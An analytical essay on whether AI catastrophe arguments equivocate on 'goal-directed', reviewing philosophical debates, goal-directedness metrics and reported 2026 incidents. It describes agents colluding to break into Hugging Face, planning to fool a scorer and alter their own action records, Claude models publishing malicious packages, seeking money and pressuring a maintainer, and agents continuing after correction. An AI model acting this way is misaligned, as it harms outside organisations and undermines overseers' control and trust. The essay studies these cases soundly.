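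This version doesn't assume that the system values its own survival or has a goal lasting for years. A system whose only goal is to finish a task by Friday might still work around an engineer who tries to stop it on Wednesday. It would then resist correction, which is one feature of strong goal-directedness, without having the long horizon that a plan to seize power requires.

A reviewer who discussed Soares's post noted that the same ability can lead AI systems to find solutions nobody had thought of and to score well without doing the task. The reviewer thought wanting and the ability to do long tasks were related in the same way, but denied that this shows we are doomed. Developers could give a system other motives, keep humans involved, or perhaps find a way to build the wish to finish a task so that it never extends to turning against people.

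In ordinary work, other motives limit people's persistence. A good builder works around bad weather, late deliveries and missing tools, but stops when the client cancels the job. Telling a cancellation from a late delivery takes skill, and a more capable system may be better at it. How far a system's habit of overcoming obstacles extends to people who get in its way is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could change with the training.

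### Asking for evidence

The most combative critics of the 2025 book complain that it offers no such evidence. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, call its theory unfalsifiable. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone. The book argues that we can learn little from a friendly manner, because developers trained the systems to appear friendly. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

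The critics also reject the comparison with evolution, arguing that "you do get what you train for." Natural selection can influence a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts all of a network's parameters directly, so they think it is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

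Most of this concerns what AI systems will want rather than whether they will want anything. If developers train systems to finish long tasks and get what they train for, those systems will pursue long tasks. The critics can therefore accept the agency premise in its weak sense and still deny that catastrophe is likely. The cookie comparison also favors the critics more than it should, because we know much more about why colleagues bake than about why networks behave as they do.

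The demand for evidence is still reasonable. One reader objected that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little. That could be true, but the objection can be used to dismiss any amount of good behaviour unless someone says beforehand how capable a system has to be. A commenter on Soares's post asked him for predictions and himself predicted that AI systems will manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without any general goals that carry over between situations.

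Testers could compare the two views by giving a series of increasingly capable models the same long tasks and varying what gets in the way:

| What happens during the task | If the habit extends to people | If the system pursues only what its user asks |
|---|---|---|
| A program crashes | It finds another way | It finds another way |
| The user withdraws access to a tool | It looks for a way to get the access back | It does without the tool, or reports that it can't finish |
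| The user changes the target | It drifts back to the old target | It switches to the new one |
| The user cancels the job | It delays, or carries on | It stops |

The crash measures competence, and the other three events show what the models use that competence for. Suppose the share of crashes the models overcome rises from 40% for the weakest model to 90% for the strongest. If the share of cancellations they ignore also rises, from 2% to 30%, that supports the idea of a general habit. If it stays at 2%, competence has grown without an increase in resistance, at least across these models.

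The instructions have to be clear, because a system might carry on after an ambiguous message without resisting anyone. Testers would also need to know how developers had trained each model. If the developers had rewarded a model for stopping on request, a good result would show that training can limit the habit, but not what the model would have done otherwise. The most informative comparison would be between two versions of the same model that had practised the same long tasks, where only one version had ever had a task cancelled.

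## What tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about the goals of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test directly whether language-model agents have goals. Since the summer of 2026, detailed records have also been available of agents attacking real organisations during tests. This evidence bears on three claims: that agents pursue a task while working on it, that they take harmful steps nobody requested to finish it, and that they have goals that persist after it ends.

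### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures a system's goal-directedness by how much better an observer can predict its choices when assuming it has a certain goal than when guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse that can run left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The observer imagines a range of mice that reach the cheese more or less often and are otherwise as random as possible, and picks the one that best predicts the real mouse. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

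MEG = max E[Σ (log *p*(choice) − log(1/*n*))], summed over the mouse's decisions.

Here *p*(choice) is the probability that the imagined mouse makes the same choice as the real one, and *n* is the number of options. The imagined mouse that best matches the real one also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The real mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away gets the same score, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well.

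This measure would be useless if a goal could be about anything, because any system that never acts at random would get the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. Rohin Shah's constructed utility functions describe goals of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing goals that concern something other than the system's own actions, such as the state of the world. They point out that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little, because writing that text is how it acts. A system can also get a misleadingly low score if nobody thinks to measure the goal it pursues.

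In one experiment, researchers widened the target area in a small simulated world from one square to four. The agent's score for aiming at the target fell, although it always behaved perfectly. More ways of behaving succeed when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that finishes a long job full of obstacles gives much better evidence of a goal than one that answers an easy question.

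They also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. In principle, testers can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the distant future. But the inference doesn't work in reverse, because an agent that works hard for a result tomorrow may care about nothing after that. The experiments so far cover only tiny simulated worlds, and the calculation may be too demanding for large ones.

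### Whether models do their best

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a group that includes Shah, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best result it could have achieved with its own abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

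In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly off. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose separate tests show that a model measures well enough to build a 17-centimetre tower, but it builds a 16-centimetre one. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

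Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times at each number of blocks. Most models scored below the maximum on some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

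The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on all four main tasks, and in a similar order in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Goal-directedness therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, and it did not simply track ability. This supports the claim that models pursue tasks, though in early 2025 they did so with only partial effort. The models tested are much less capable than those of late 2026, and the test covers only the goal given in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be making too little effort, or it may be following a preference for short answers that it acquired in training.

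### Consistent errors and random errors

A system that pursues a goal of its own should go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for such consistency by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". Suppose two coding agents each pass five of ten tests on average. The first fails the same five every time, so its error of 0.5 is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second passes each test half the time. Its error is also 0.5, but variance contributes 0.25, half the total, so its incoherence is 0.5.

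Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. This could be because harder tasks take longer, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The random share of errors was still clearly larger in the longer attempts, although these were about as successful as the shorter ones.

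Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, they improved faster at identifying where to go than at keeping to the path. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

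This is evidence against the most frightening version of the agency premise, in which every gain in ability makes a system more single-minded. But all the main measurements used tasks with a known right answer. When a model writes a faulty program, it has usually made a mistake, which is weak evidence of what it would pursue given the chance. Hägele and colleagues also expect consistent errors to dominate if developers reward the wrong thing, because a capable model will then learn the wrong thing well. Many of the agents in the 2026 incidents did go wrong in the same direction.

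### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators learned in six days at OpenAI about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had first looked for ways to cheat because their exercise was accidentally impossible.

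The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI would score the exercise. Within hours of making contact, they had a way to work out the answers. But they thought the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had found by the wrong route. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the answers they already had.

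This attack is strong evidence that agents pursue tasks and take harmful steps nobody asked for. The agents divided up the work, dropped plans that failed and kept at the same problem for several days. METR counted 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Reflexes could hardly have produced all this behaviour, nor could random error have led so many agents in the same direction.

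Some agents also risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that had little time left, and pressed those that had already spoiled their chances by seeing a forbidden answer. These volunteers had little to lose, but helping would still not have benefited an agent that cared only about its own score. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", which doesn't fit the simple picture in which each agent maximizes its own reward.

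At least a fifth of the agents METR examined were interested in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% made small trial alterations. In the cases METR saw, the reasons the agents wrote down were about the automated scorer, not about hiding anything from people.

The investigators had to rely heavily on an OpenAI model to read the records and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removal that mattered to the conclusions is noted in the report.

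### Attacks during other tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents. In each, a Claude model was working on a hacking exercise that another organisation had built. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it had looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. It did this without being asked, because money would help with the task, as instrumental convergence predicts, but it looked for only enough to make one small purchase.

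In the other cases, an internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated organisations, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine test. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had turned off some of their safety filters. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no known harm. In the most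 serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

### Belief that the setting was simulated

Mythos 5 may have mistaken the real internet for a simulation, much as a pilot might crash a real plane that she thought was a flight simulator. Her mistake would be terrible, but it wouldn't show that she wanted to kill anyone. Mythos 5 had read that it had no internet access, and it kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic tested this explanation by restarting the model at chosen points in the record, changing the evidence it saw and observing what it did next.

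Some results support the explanation. When the record included a flat statement that the target was a live system on the public internet, the model never carried out its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to do the same thing. The internal research model stopped its attack in only 5.5% of ordinary replays. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped in every replay, and when the statement said the internet was simulated, it never stopped.

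Other results suggest that Mythos 5 believed whatever let it continue. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this of 1% of them. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to the attack, stronger hints that the target was real increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But the share of replays in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. When it admitted that it might be doing harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

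Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Its tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave some signs of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers those signs weak. The model may not have been hiding a correct belief, just as people can persuade themselves of convenient things without quite lying. The effect on the outside systems was the same either way.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which reports replays of its own scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. The belief that the scenario was simulated therefore explains much less here than in Anthropic's replays. It is also a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack, since those agents knew they were going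 outside their task.

### Playing the part of a hacker

All these agents were doing hacking exercises, some with an invented story and a fictional company to attack. A language model can write in the voice of almost any character, so the agents may have been playing determined hackers without having aims of their own.

The behaviour of Opus 4.7 fits this quite well. It recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

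Role-play is a less natural explanation of the Hugging Face case. An agent playing a hacker would try to break into the target, but many agents spent their time studying the scorer, which was part of the test and not the story, and planning to deceive it. METR (2025) had already found models cheating on its evaluations even though the models were aware that users did not want this.

Even where the role-play explanation is right, it bears more on where an agent's goal comes from than on whether the agent has one. An agent that plays a determined hacker for 34 hours, and finds a new route whenever one is blocked, is goal-directed for those 34 hours. If the goal disappears when the exercise ends, the role has produced weak goal-directedness.

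### Carrying on for too long

The agents may also have been too persistent, working on a task when they should have given up, without having any goal beyond it. OpenAI calls the main model in the Hugging Face attack the "highly-persistent internal model". Many of the exercises in that incident were impossible. Cyber Daily reports that AISI's tasks had no apparent solution either, and that AISI believed this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods.

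Anthropic's replays give the best evidence for this reading. In one experiment, a message reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were fair game. The reminder's effect depended on how recently the model had seen it:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This looks more like a model carrying on with its task than a plan to resist. A system determined to defeat its overseers would be unlikely to stop nine times out of ten because of a reminder. But an instruction that loses half its effect within two turns is a poor safeguard for a job of 1,800 steps. What the model does in the meantime is still real resistance to correction, even if it does not come from a wish to survive.

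In another experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if something in its environment had failed. When restarted from the point where its original target had gone offline, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted from a later point, where its reasoning had turned to whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. This comes close to the test of cancelling a job, except that the model was allowed to stop rather than ordered to. The result counts strongly against a lasting goal of breaking into things. The model kept attacking largely because it had a task and no permitted way to end it.

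Over-persistence is weak goal-directedness with poor limits, and it was enough to make agents look for money, deceive people and break into companies. It doesn't explain why some Hugging Face agents were ready to sacrifice their own task for the group.

### Cheating and ability

One version of Nate Soares's argument implies that a general habit of overcoming obstacles grows with competence. If so, the most capable models should break rules most often. Models do often break rules. The Decoder reports that every leading model tested in AISI's hacking evaluations tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out forbidden actions after raising concerns about them. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and it counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Its automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could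 be higher.

But such behaviour doesn't have to grow with each new generation of models. When Anthropic simulated its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Those two models also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning in a new test, and the rates have generally fallen across Anthropic's released models. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the problem, but more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in the same test. How far a model goes to finish a task therefore seems to depend on its training as well as its ability.

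Newer models may be better at recognising tests, which could explain at least part of the improvement. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also stated more often that they were being tested. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. These results don't show how the models would behave if they thought the setting was real. AISI also warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and more harmful when they work.

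### Looking for goals that outlast the task

An agent with a lasting goal would pursue the same outcome across unrelated tasks, or carry on after its job was over. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. At Hugging Face, nearly all of the agents' large joint projects were ways to score well on the exercises.

In two details of that case, agents came closer to pursuing longer-term goals. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and far more time left, so that the work could continue. Other agents arranged for information to reach the group after they had submitted their own work and stopped running. These agents were trying to affect events after their own episodes, which training on separate tasks gives them no direct reason to do. But they were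 still aiming for success on the same set of exercises, within days.

Nobody has investigated the agents' goals very thoroughly. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Good conduct is also weak evidence of good goals because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with the wrong goals may find it useful to appear helpful. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. The model acted recklessly without trying to conceal it, so such tests could also miss a goal that a system had reason to hide.

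On the other hand, the Hugging Face agents discussed their cheating freely in their written reasoning. They worked hard on ways to change the record of their actions but showed no interest in changing that reasoning. If they had been pursuing a larger plan as well, one might expect a trace of it in the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR obtained, and METR reports none.

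## Whether the two premises mean the same thing by goal-directed

Suppose a bakery gives an AI agent 2,000 dollars a week to keep its storeroom stocked. Every Monday the agent gets a list of what the bakers need. It compares suppliers, haggles over the price of butter, finds another mill when a flour delivery fails to arrive, and stops when it has bought everything on the list or spent the money. It plans, works around obstacles and gets the result the bakery wanted, so it is goal-directed in the weak sense.

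A second agent is goal-directed in the strong sense. Its goal is that the bakery never runs short of anything, and it treats the weekly budget as another obstacle. It might exaggerate shortages to get more money, open credit accounts in the owner's name, buy a share in the mill, and lock the owner out when she tries to go back to ordering by phone.

Most of the evidence for the agency premise concerns agents like the first, but the conditional premise is most convincing for agents like the second. If "goal-directed" means different things in the two premises, both could be true without making catastrophe likely.

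### Pseudo-agents

Katja Grace raised this objection in 2022, in the AI Impacts list of counterarguments. She found it unclear whether the goal-directedness favoured by economic pressure, training or coherence arguments is the kind that implies "a zealous drive to control the universe".

Grace's model of the zealous kind is the utility maximizer, which can use anything that gives it influence over outcomes. She imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. They could settle on red cubes, but both projects need energy, so they conflict if there isn't enough for both. Similarly, a maximizer whose only goal was full storerooms would compete with everyone else for land, fuel and labour.

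A system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every good opportunity to do so. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards particular goals but isn't a utility maximizer. Every real agent is a pseudo-agent, because no physical system can do enough computation to find the best action in every situation.

Grace places pseudo-agents on a spectrum that starts with an ordinary thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and one that also controls the windows. Much further along is a system that takes every well-priced opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees. It upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the owner's culture and builds a huge mining empire. The bakery's first agent falls somewhere past the thermostat that controls the windows, and its second is further along, towards the system with the mining empire.

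Grace also describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome much more likely but act even less like maximizers than people do. They might not search for new methods, or change themselves to pursue the outcome more consistently. The house-tidying robot that runs on fixed rules is one example. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024) gives horses as another example. They are weakly agentic, and are plausibly worth much more to us than horses that zealously optimized for something would be.

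A pseudo-agent isn't necessarily safe. Grace thinks humans might not be very far along the spectrum, yet they seem "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". Defenders of the argument therefore need to show only that AI systems will get far enough along to be dangerous, even if they never become perfect maximizers.

### Forces of unknown strength

Grace's second objection is that nobody knows how goal-directed a system must be to bring disaster. If a utility maximizer would bring disaster and a rock wouldn't, the danger begins somewhere between them. Nobody knows how strongly markets, training and coherence push systems toward goal-directedness either. Expecting some push is therefore not enough reason to expect disaster, let alone by a particular date.

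Suppose we score goal-directedness from 0 for rocks to 100 for perfect maximizers. Purchasing agents start at 20, and competition adds 3 points a year. If the danger begins at 35, they reach it in five years, but if it begins at 80, they take twenty. The pressure might also weaken as the agents improve, so that they level off at 50 and never reach 80. Showing that the pressure exists isn't enough to tell which of these cases is true. AI Impacts makes the same point on its 2024 page, calling the success of the argument "a quantitative question, not an analytical one".

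Grace also described how the world might look if the forces turned out to be too weak. Most demand would be for systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as image generators, and companies could easily avoid building agents if they wanted to. There would be many "vaguely agentic things", but they wouldn't cause much trouble. Some of this is out of date, because agents are now an ordinary product and several attacked real organisations in 2026. But those attacks fell far short of catastrophe, and we can't tell from them where the threshold is.

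A single scale is also a simplification. Grace suspects that making consistent choices and changing oneself to become more consistent are quite different traits. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. A purchasing agent, for example, could plan well and still need its owner's approval for every order. *Agency is not a natural kind* goes further and treats agency as a lens people constructed to make sense of complicated behaviour. The lens works well for other people but may mislead us about AI.

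### The dilemma

To test the argument, we can choose one meaning of "goal-directed" and keep it in both premises.

With the weak meaning, the agency premise is well supported. Customers buy agents that finish tasks, developers reward models for finishing them, and in tests, models pursue them for hours or days. But the conditional premise now implies that catastrophe is likely if advanced AI systems resemble the bakery's first agent. That agent could do damage, for example by ordering the wrong flour or breaking into a supplier's website to fill its list. But it would have little reason to seek control of the world, because its aim is satisfied once the storeroom is full and there are far more direct ways to buy butter by Friday.

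With the strong meaning, the conditional premise is much more plausible, at least for powerful systems whose goals conflict with ours. But the agency premise then becomes the claim that developers will build systems like the second agent. Sales of systems like the first agent are poor evidence for that claim, because the bakery never wanted the second kind.

The standard defence of the conditional premise tends to rely on a strong sense of "goal-directed". Thorstad points out that many arguments for agents pursuing power because it is useful rest on the assumption that we can model AI systems as optimizing goals, often by maximizing expected utility. This assumption describes an ideal maximizer better than it describes an animal such as a horse.

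A defender might look for a meaning in between. Suppose the bakery gives its agent a budget for the year, tells it to keep costs down, and lets it sign contracts. Influence over suppliers is now more useful to the agent, and the owner might well want an agent like this. Both premises may be fairly plausible at some level of goal-directedness. However, a more demanding meaning generally makes the conditional easier to support and the agency premise harder, so the defender has to show that both are plausible at the same level.

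*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists three properties that a system must have to pose the dangers it describes: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. Its modest definition of goal-directedness suits a claim about what danger requires, because a system without even a preference between two outcomes lacks one of the three properties. But the conditional premise is that goal-directedness leads to danger, which is much harder to defend with a modest definition.

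### Equivocation and the linking premise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the fallacy of equivocation as an argument that exploits the ambiguity of a term occurring at least twice. For example, someone might argue that this seat is free, that free things cost nothing, and that this seat therefore costs nothing. "Free" means "unoccupied" in the first premise and "without charge" in the second. Each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an unoccupied seat can still require a ticket.

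With the two meanings written out, the AI argument becomes:

- Advanced AI systems will be weakly goal-directed.
- If advanced AI systems are strongly goal-directed, catastrophe is likely.
- So catastrophe is likely.

This is a different fault from circularity. A doubter can examine both premises without first deciding whether catastrophe is likely, and might reasonably accept both, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. So splitting the argument could fully answer the charge of circularity and still leave it invalid.

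If the two premises mean different things by "goal-directed", a third premise can repair the argument by linking them. This linking premise is the claim that the agency arguments support the kind of goal-directedness that the conditional premise needs. A defender can support it by showing that systems built to finish tasks will also have the features of strong goal-directedness, or will acquire them later. Alternatively, a defender can show that weak goal-directedness is enough for catastrophe, so the conditional premise doesn't need the strong kind.

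Either way, the link needs its own evidence. Sales of purchasing agents support the agency premise in its weak sense, but they don't show that those agents will resist their owners. A defender can't establish the link by including resistance in the definition of goal-directedness, because the agency premise would then need evidence that sales figures don't provide.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* shows how easy it is to overlook the link. It counts a chess program as an agent and grants that agency "itself isn't inherently risky". It then claims that tools "naturally evolve toward agency" because complex tasks require autonomous optimization under uncertainty, and that agency enables systems to work for their own preservation. The bakery's first agent already copes with uncertainty, since it can't know which delivery will fail, but that gives it no reason to keep itself running until Saturday.

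### What the evidence supports

We can compare the five features that danger seems to require with the three arguments for the agency premise:

| Feature | Economic demand | Training on long tasks | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for outcomes in the world | Yes: the owner wants a full storeroom | Yes, if developers score real results | Yes: the agent has to steer around failed deliveries |
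| A long horizon | Partly: some buyers want help with long projects | Only to the end of an episode | Only as long as the task |
| No built-in limit | Little: the owner wants the agent to keep to its budget | Depends on whether overspending lowers the score | No |
| Consistency | Yes, within the job | Yes, within an episode | Yes, within the task |
| Resistance to correction | No: the owner wants to be able to cancel | Depends on whether developers reward stopping | Possibly, if the agent treats people as obstacles |

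The three arguments mostly support the same two features, concern for outcomes and consistency. Together they make those features very likely, but they can't establish the other features of strong goal-directedness. Another argument that AI systems will pursue their tasks would therefore add little to the case for strong goal-directedness. That case still lacks evidence that the systems will pursue their aims without limits and that those aims will outlast the job. The incidents of 2026 provide some direct support for resistance to correction, though the agents seem to have resisted mainly to finish their tasks.

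An agent could also have all five features to a mild degree. It might look a month ahead, overspend slightly and argue before accepting a cancellation. The table can't show whether such an agent would be dangerous, because that depends on Grace's threshold, which is unknown.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, had already accused the standard argument of equivocating on another word. They reconstruct it from two premises:

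- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think each premise is true of a different kind of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a generally intelligent system presumably could too, and it might then abandon a terrible goal. A purely instrumental system might be unable to consider anything outside its task, as a chess program can't consider anything outside the game.

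Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. They complain that stories of AI catastrophe draw on both. In these stories, a system playing Go can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but cannot realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason for it to have the first thought and not the second.

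Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could evaluate whether its goal was a good one, but its only standard for comparing goals would be its present goal. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would consider whether switching to protecting ecosystems would produce more paperclips. Switching usually wouldn't, so the system would keep its goal. It would switch if, for example, a more powerful AI offered it a huge number of paperclips for doing so.

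Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A Go-playing superintelligence could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" means Go games won, and killing everyone would not change that number, the claim is false, and intelligence includes not believing false things. Häggström accepts that objective moral truths might complicate this answer but does not settle the issue.

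This exchange suggests that one can answer a charge of equivocation by finding a single meaning that makes both premises true. Häggström's suggestion is promising, because understanding a moral claim seems different from being moved by it. Müller and Cannon anticipate a similar suggestion but reply that it would need its own defence, since some philosophers think real moral insight brings motivation with it.

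But Häggström's reply doesn't clarify what "goal-directed" means. His paperclip maximizer is strongly goal-directed by assumption, so its reasons for keeping its goal don't apply to an agent whose goal expires on Friday. He points out that if the system switched to a worthier goal, its original goal must have been something like "make paperclips until something better turns up". By the same reasoning, "fill this list unless the owner cancels it" is a valid goal, and an agent with that goal has no reason to resist a cancellation.

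### Objectives that people can't achieve

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept a weak meaning of "goal-directed" and try to show that it is enough. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, regardless of how it works internally. They argue that people will build such systems because they want things done, and that how dangerous the systems are depends on how difficult the objective is.

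Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that a system could reliably drive a car across town without being dangerous. But if humanity as a whole can't currently achieve an objective, a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find new and strange methods. They expect most of these methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

They also expect people to keep setting harder objectives. Some, such as preventing all diseases, are hard in themselves, and others become harder because of competition. For example, an AI system might learn to win elections for one party by placing advertisements well, but winning becomes harder once the other party has a similar system. Eventually, they argue, people will want AI systems to do things that are harder than disempowering humanity.

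This reply supplies a linking premise. It replaces strong goal-directedness with weak goal-directedness plus a very difficult objective, and gives reasons to expect both. It also doesn't require a system to look as far ahead. Jenner and Treutlein think that if an AI system could take over the world within a year, doing so might be the most natural way to achieve a goal for the next few years.

The argument is weakest where it infers that strange methods will be dangerous. AlphaGo's 37th move surprised experts, but it was still only a move in a game of Go. A new cure might likewise be a molecule nobody had thought of testing. Even if most possible methods involve gaining power, a system won't necessarily choose among them at random, and developers can penalise some methods. Jenner and Treutlein accept that systems could pursue very difficult objectives safely, but think nobody yet knows how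 to build such systems.

Rohin Shah has described a kind of thinking that would make the worry about AI risk reasonable. A system considers many plans, predicts the results of each, rates those results by a measure that doesn't match what people want, and carries out the plan with the highest rating. Plans that take power away from people will often rate highly, but they may not rate highest if the measure subtracts points for going over budget or ignoring the owner. So the argument also needs a reason to think that developers will fail to include the right limits.

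Jenner and Treutlein agree that people are unlikely to build systems they know will turn out badly, but argue that developers might not notice gradual harm, and that safety methods might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. These are plausible ways for the link to hold, but showing that they are likely would take more evidence. They acknowledge that the part of their case about how difficult the relevant objectives are rests on "fuzzy intuitions" they can't yet quantify.

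### Whether weak agents matter

In a much shorter answer to Grace, Nate Soares wrote that narrow systems that don't optimize can exist but won't matter. On this view, even a million well-behaved purchasing agents wouldn't matter, because the future depends on whichever system is best at achieving its goals.

Soares's one-line reply grants Grace that harmless systems are possible, but assumes that someone will also build a strongly goal-directed system and that the weaker ones won't be able to stop it. The argument is invalid without both claims, and he doesn't argue for either. The word "narrow" also leaves out some of the systems Grace had in mind, such as her imagined Walmart strategist, which could matter a great deal without wanting to control the universe.

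Another reply to Grace argues that as more groups build advanced AI, the chance grows that at least one will produce a zealous system, deliberately or by accident. The other systems would then have to protect us from it. But people who feel reassured by weak agents tend to give two reasons that don't fit together well: that weak agents are safe because they don't make ruthless long-term plans, and that they will foresee and block whatever a ruthless planner might try.

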